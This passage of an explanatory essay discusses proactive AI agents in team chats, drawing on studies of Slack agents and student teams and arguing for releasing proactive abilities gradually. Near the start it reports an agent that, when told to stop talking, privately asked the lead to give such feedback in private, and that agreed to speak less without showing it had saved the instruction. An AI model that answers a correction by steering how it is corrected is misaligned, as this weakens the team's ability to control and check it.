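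Asking the agent to speak less was also unreliable. One interviewee said that it would agree to respond less often, but they couldn't tell whether or where it had saved the instruction. When an engineering lead told it in a channel to stop talking, the agent sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback to be private in future. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the team, but for someone who wanted silence it would have been another interruption.

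Earlier research at IBM found that people wanted controls. Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, put an agent called Koala into Slack chats where small groups were brainstorming. Koala's language model drafted a reply to a message, scored how valuable the reply would be, and posted it if the score was high enough. Participants preferred having Koala to working without it, but the proactive version made them feel overwhelmed and interrupted. Scoring a reply's value doesn't account for the harm from interrupting, so an agent can post too often even when its ideas are good.

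The researchers then improved Koala's model and instructions and added a settings panel that group members could use. Participants found its contributions more timely and the controls very useful. Since the model and the controls changed together, we can't tell which improved the timing more. Houde and colleagues also ask who in the group should control the agent. If one member makes it less active, a colleague who relied on its suggestions gets fewer of them, so a team may need a shared limit for the channel and personal settings for private messages.

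### An AI teammate for students

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) followed 17 teams of undergraduates who worked with an AI teammate in weekly chats of about ten minutes. In nine teams, the agent challenged ideas when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged neglected contributions. Both versions responded to fixed triggers, such as quick agreement or a member's silence, and the software limited them to about 30% of turns.

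The study did not vary when the agent intervened or measure whether interventions came at good moments. A student might be silent because the others are ignoring them or because they are thinking, and the study can't show how often the trigger failed to distinguish the two. The study is more useful as evidence about how opinions of a proactive agent develop over several weeks.

Students rated the supportive agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session the researchers analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". But teams with the supportive agent rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end (p = 0.015). A company that tested both agents for only one session would have seen better ratings for the challenging one on both helpfulness and collaboration.

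The agent's supportive role may not explain the improvement. The teams that rated their agent least helpful improved the most, and Nixon and colleagues suggest that students may have bonded over coping with the agent. Seventeen teams are too few to separate this explanation from the effect of the agent's role.

The students also rated an agent as more helpful in sessions where it contributed more text. Longer messages and more frequent ones both add text, so this doesn't mean that more interruptions are better. But if an agent starts quietly and contributes little, people may never find it useful enough to give it more freedom.

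### Releasing proactive abilities gradually

Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams limit an agent's proactive abilities at first and release them as it proves competent. Several interviewees compared this to how a new employee starts on easy tasks. One said of Team Agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Some teams had already set their own limits. One gave the agent only low-stakes tasks in an internal chat, where colleagues could easily correct its mistakes.

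A team might start by letting the agent answer requests, then let it send unrequested suggestions to one person, and later let it post in the channel or tag people in bugs. Early mistakes would then affect few people. Such mistakes can be hard to recover from, as when one interviewee began ignoring the agent soon after learning not to trust it. A gradual release might keep people from giving up on an agent before it becomes useful.

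The strongest objection to limiting the agent's proactivity comes from the study's own researchers, who acknowledge that unlimited proactivity produced both its greatest successes and its worst failures. One interviewee said the agent had found a bug in a way no human would have tried. An agent that only answered requests would probably not have reported it.

Proving an agent's competence can also take a long time. Suppose a team wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the agent's messages cause serious trouble. It would need about 300 messages in a row without any, because an agent with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰). At two messages a day, this would take 150 working days, or about seven months. If the agent could have found one serious bug a month that nobody else was looking for, the team would miss seven early warnings. A standard of 1 in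 10 would require only 29 messages, or about three weeks. The stricter standard makes sense for tagging executives or sharing files, and the looser one for suggestions that only one person sees.

Success at one task may also be a poor predictor of success at another. An interviewee observed that agents can be great at debugging and still get social norms wrong, a combination that is less common in people. A team should therefore release each ability separately. A good record of answering requests is particularly weak evidence that an agent can act proactively, because the person who makes a request has already chosen the topic and the moment.

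Other research also casts doubt on starting quietly. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of studies of human-AI teams, reports that people prefer AI teammates that communicate proactively but don't want too many messages once the team has established its routines. That could favour communicating more at first and less later. However, the review draws partly on simulated aircraft operations, where teammates need each other's information to do a shared task. People in an office chat may have less use for constant updates.

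As a compromise, the agent could look for problems from the first day but send its unrequested findings to one volunteer, who forwards the useful ones. The team would still get warnings about unexpected bugs, and the volunteer's decisions would show how often the agent was right. However, the volunteer would receive all the interruptions, and an urgent warning might go unread while they were in a meeting. For urgent warnings, the agent could contact the owner of the affected code directly, if it could recognise urgency reliably.

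Qadri and colleagues did not test gradual release, so the case for it rests on what people said they wanted and on comparisons between agents and new colleagues. A direct test would randomly assign some teams an agent with all its proactive abilities and others an agent that gains them in stages. Researchers would need to count both the interruptions and the problems teams discovered late, because counting only interruptions would always favor a quieter agent.
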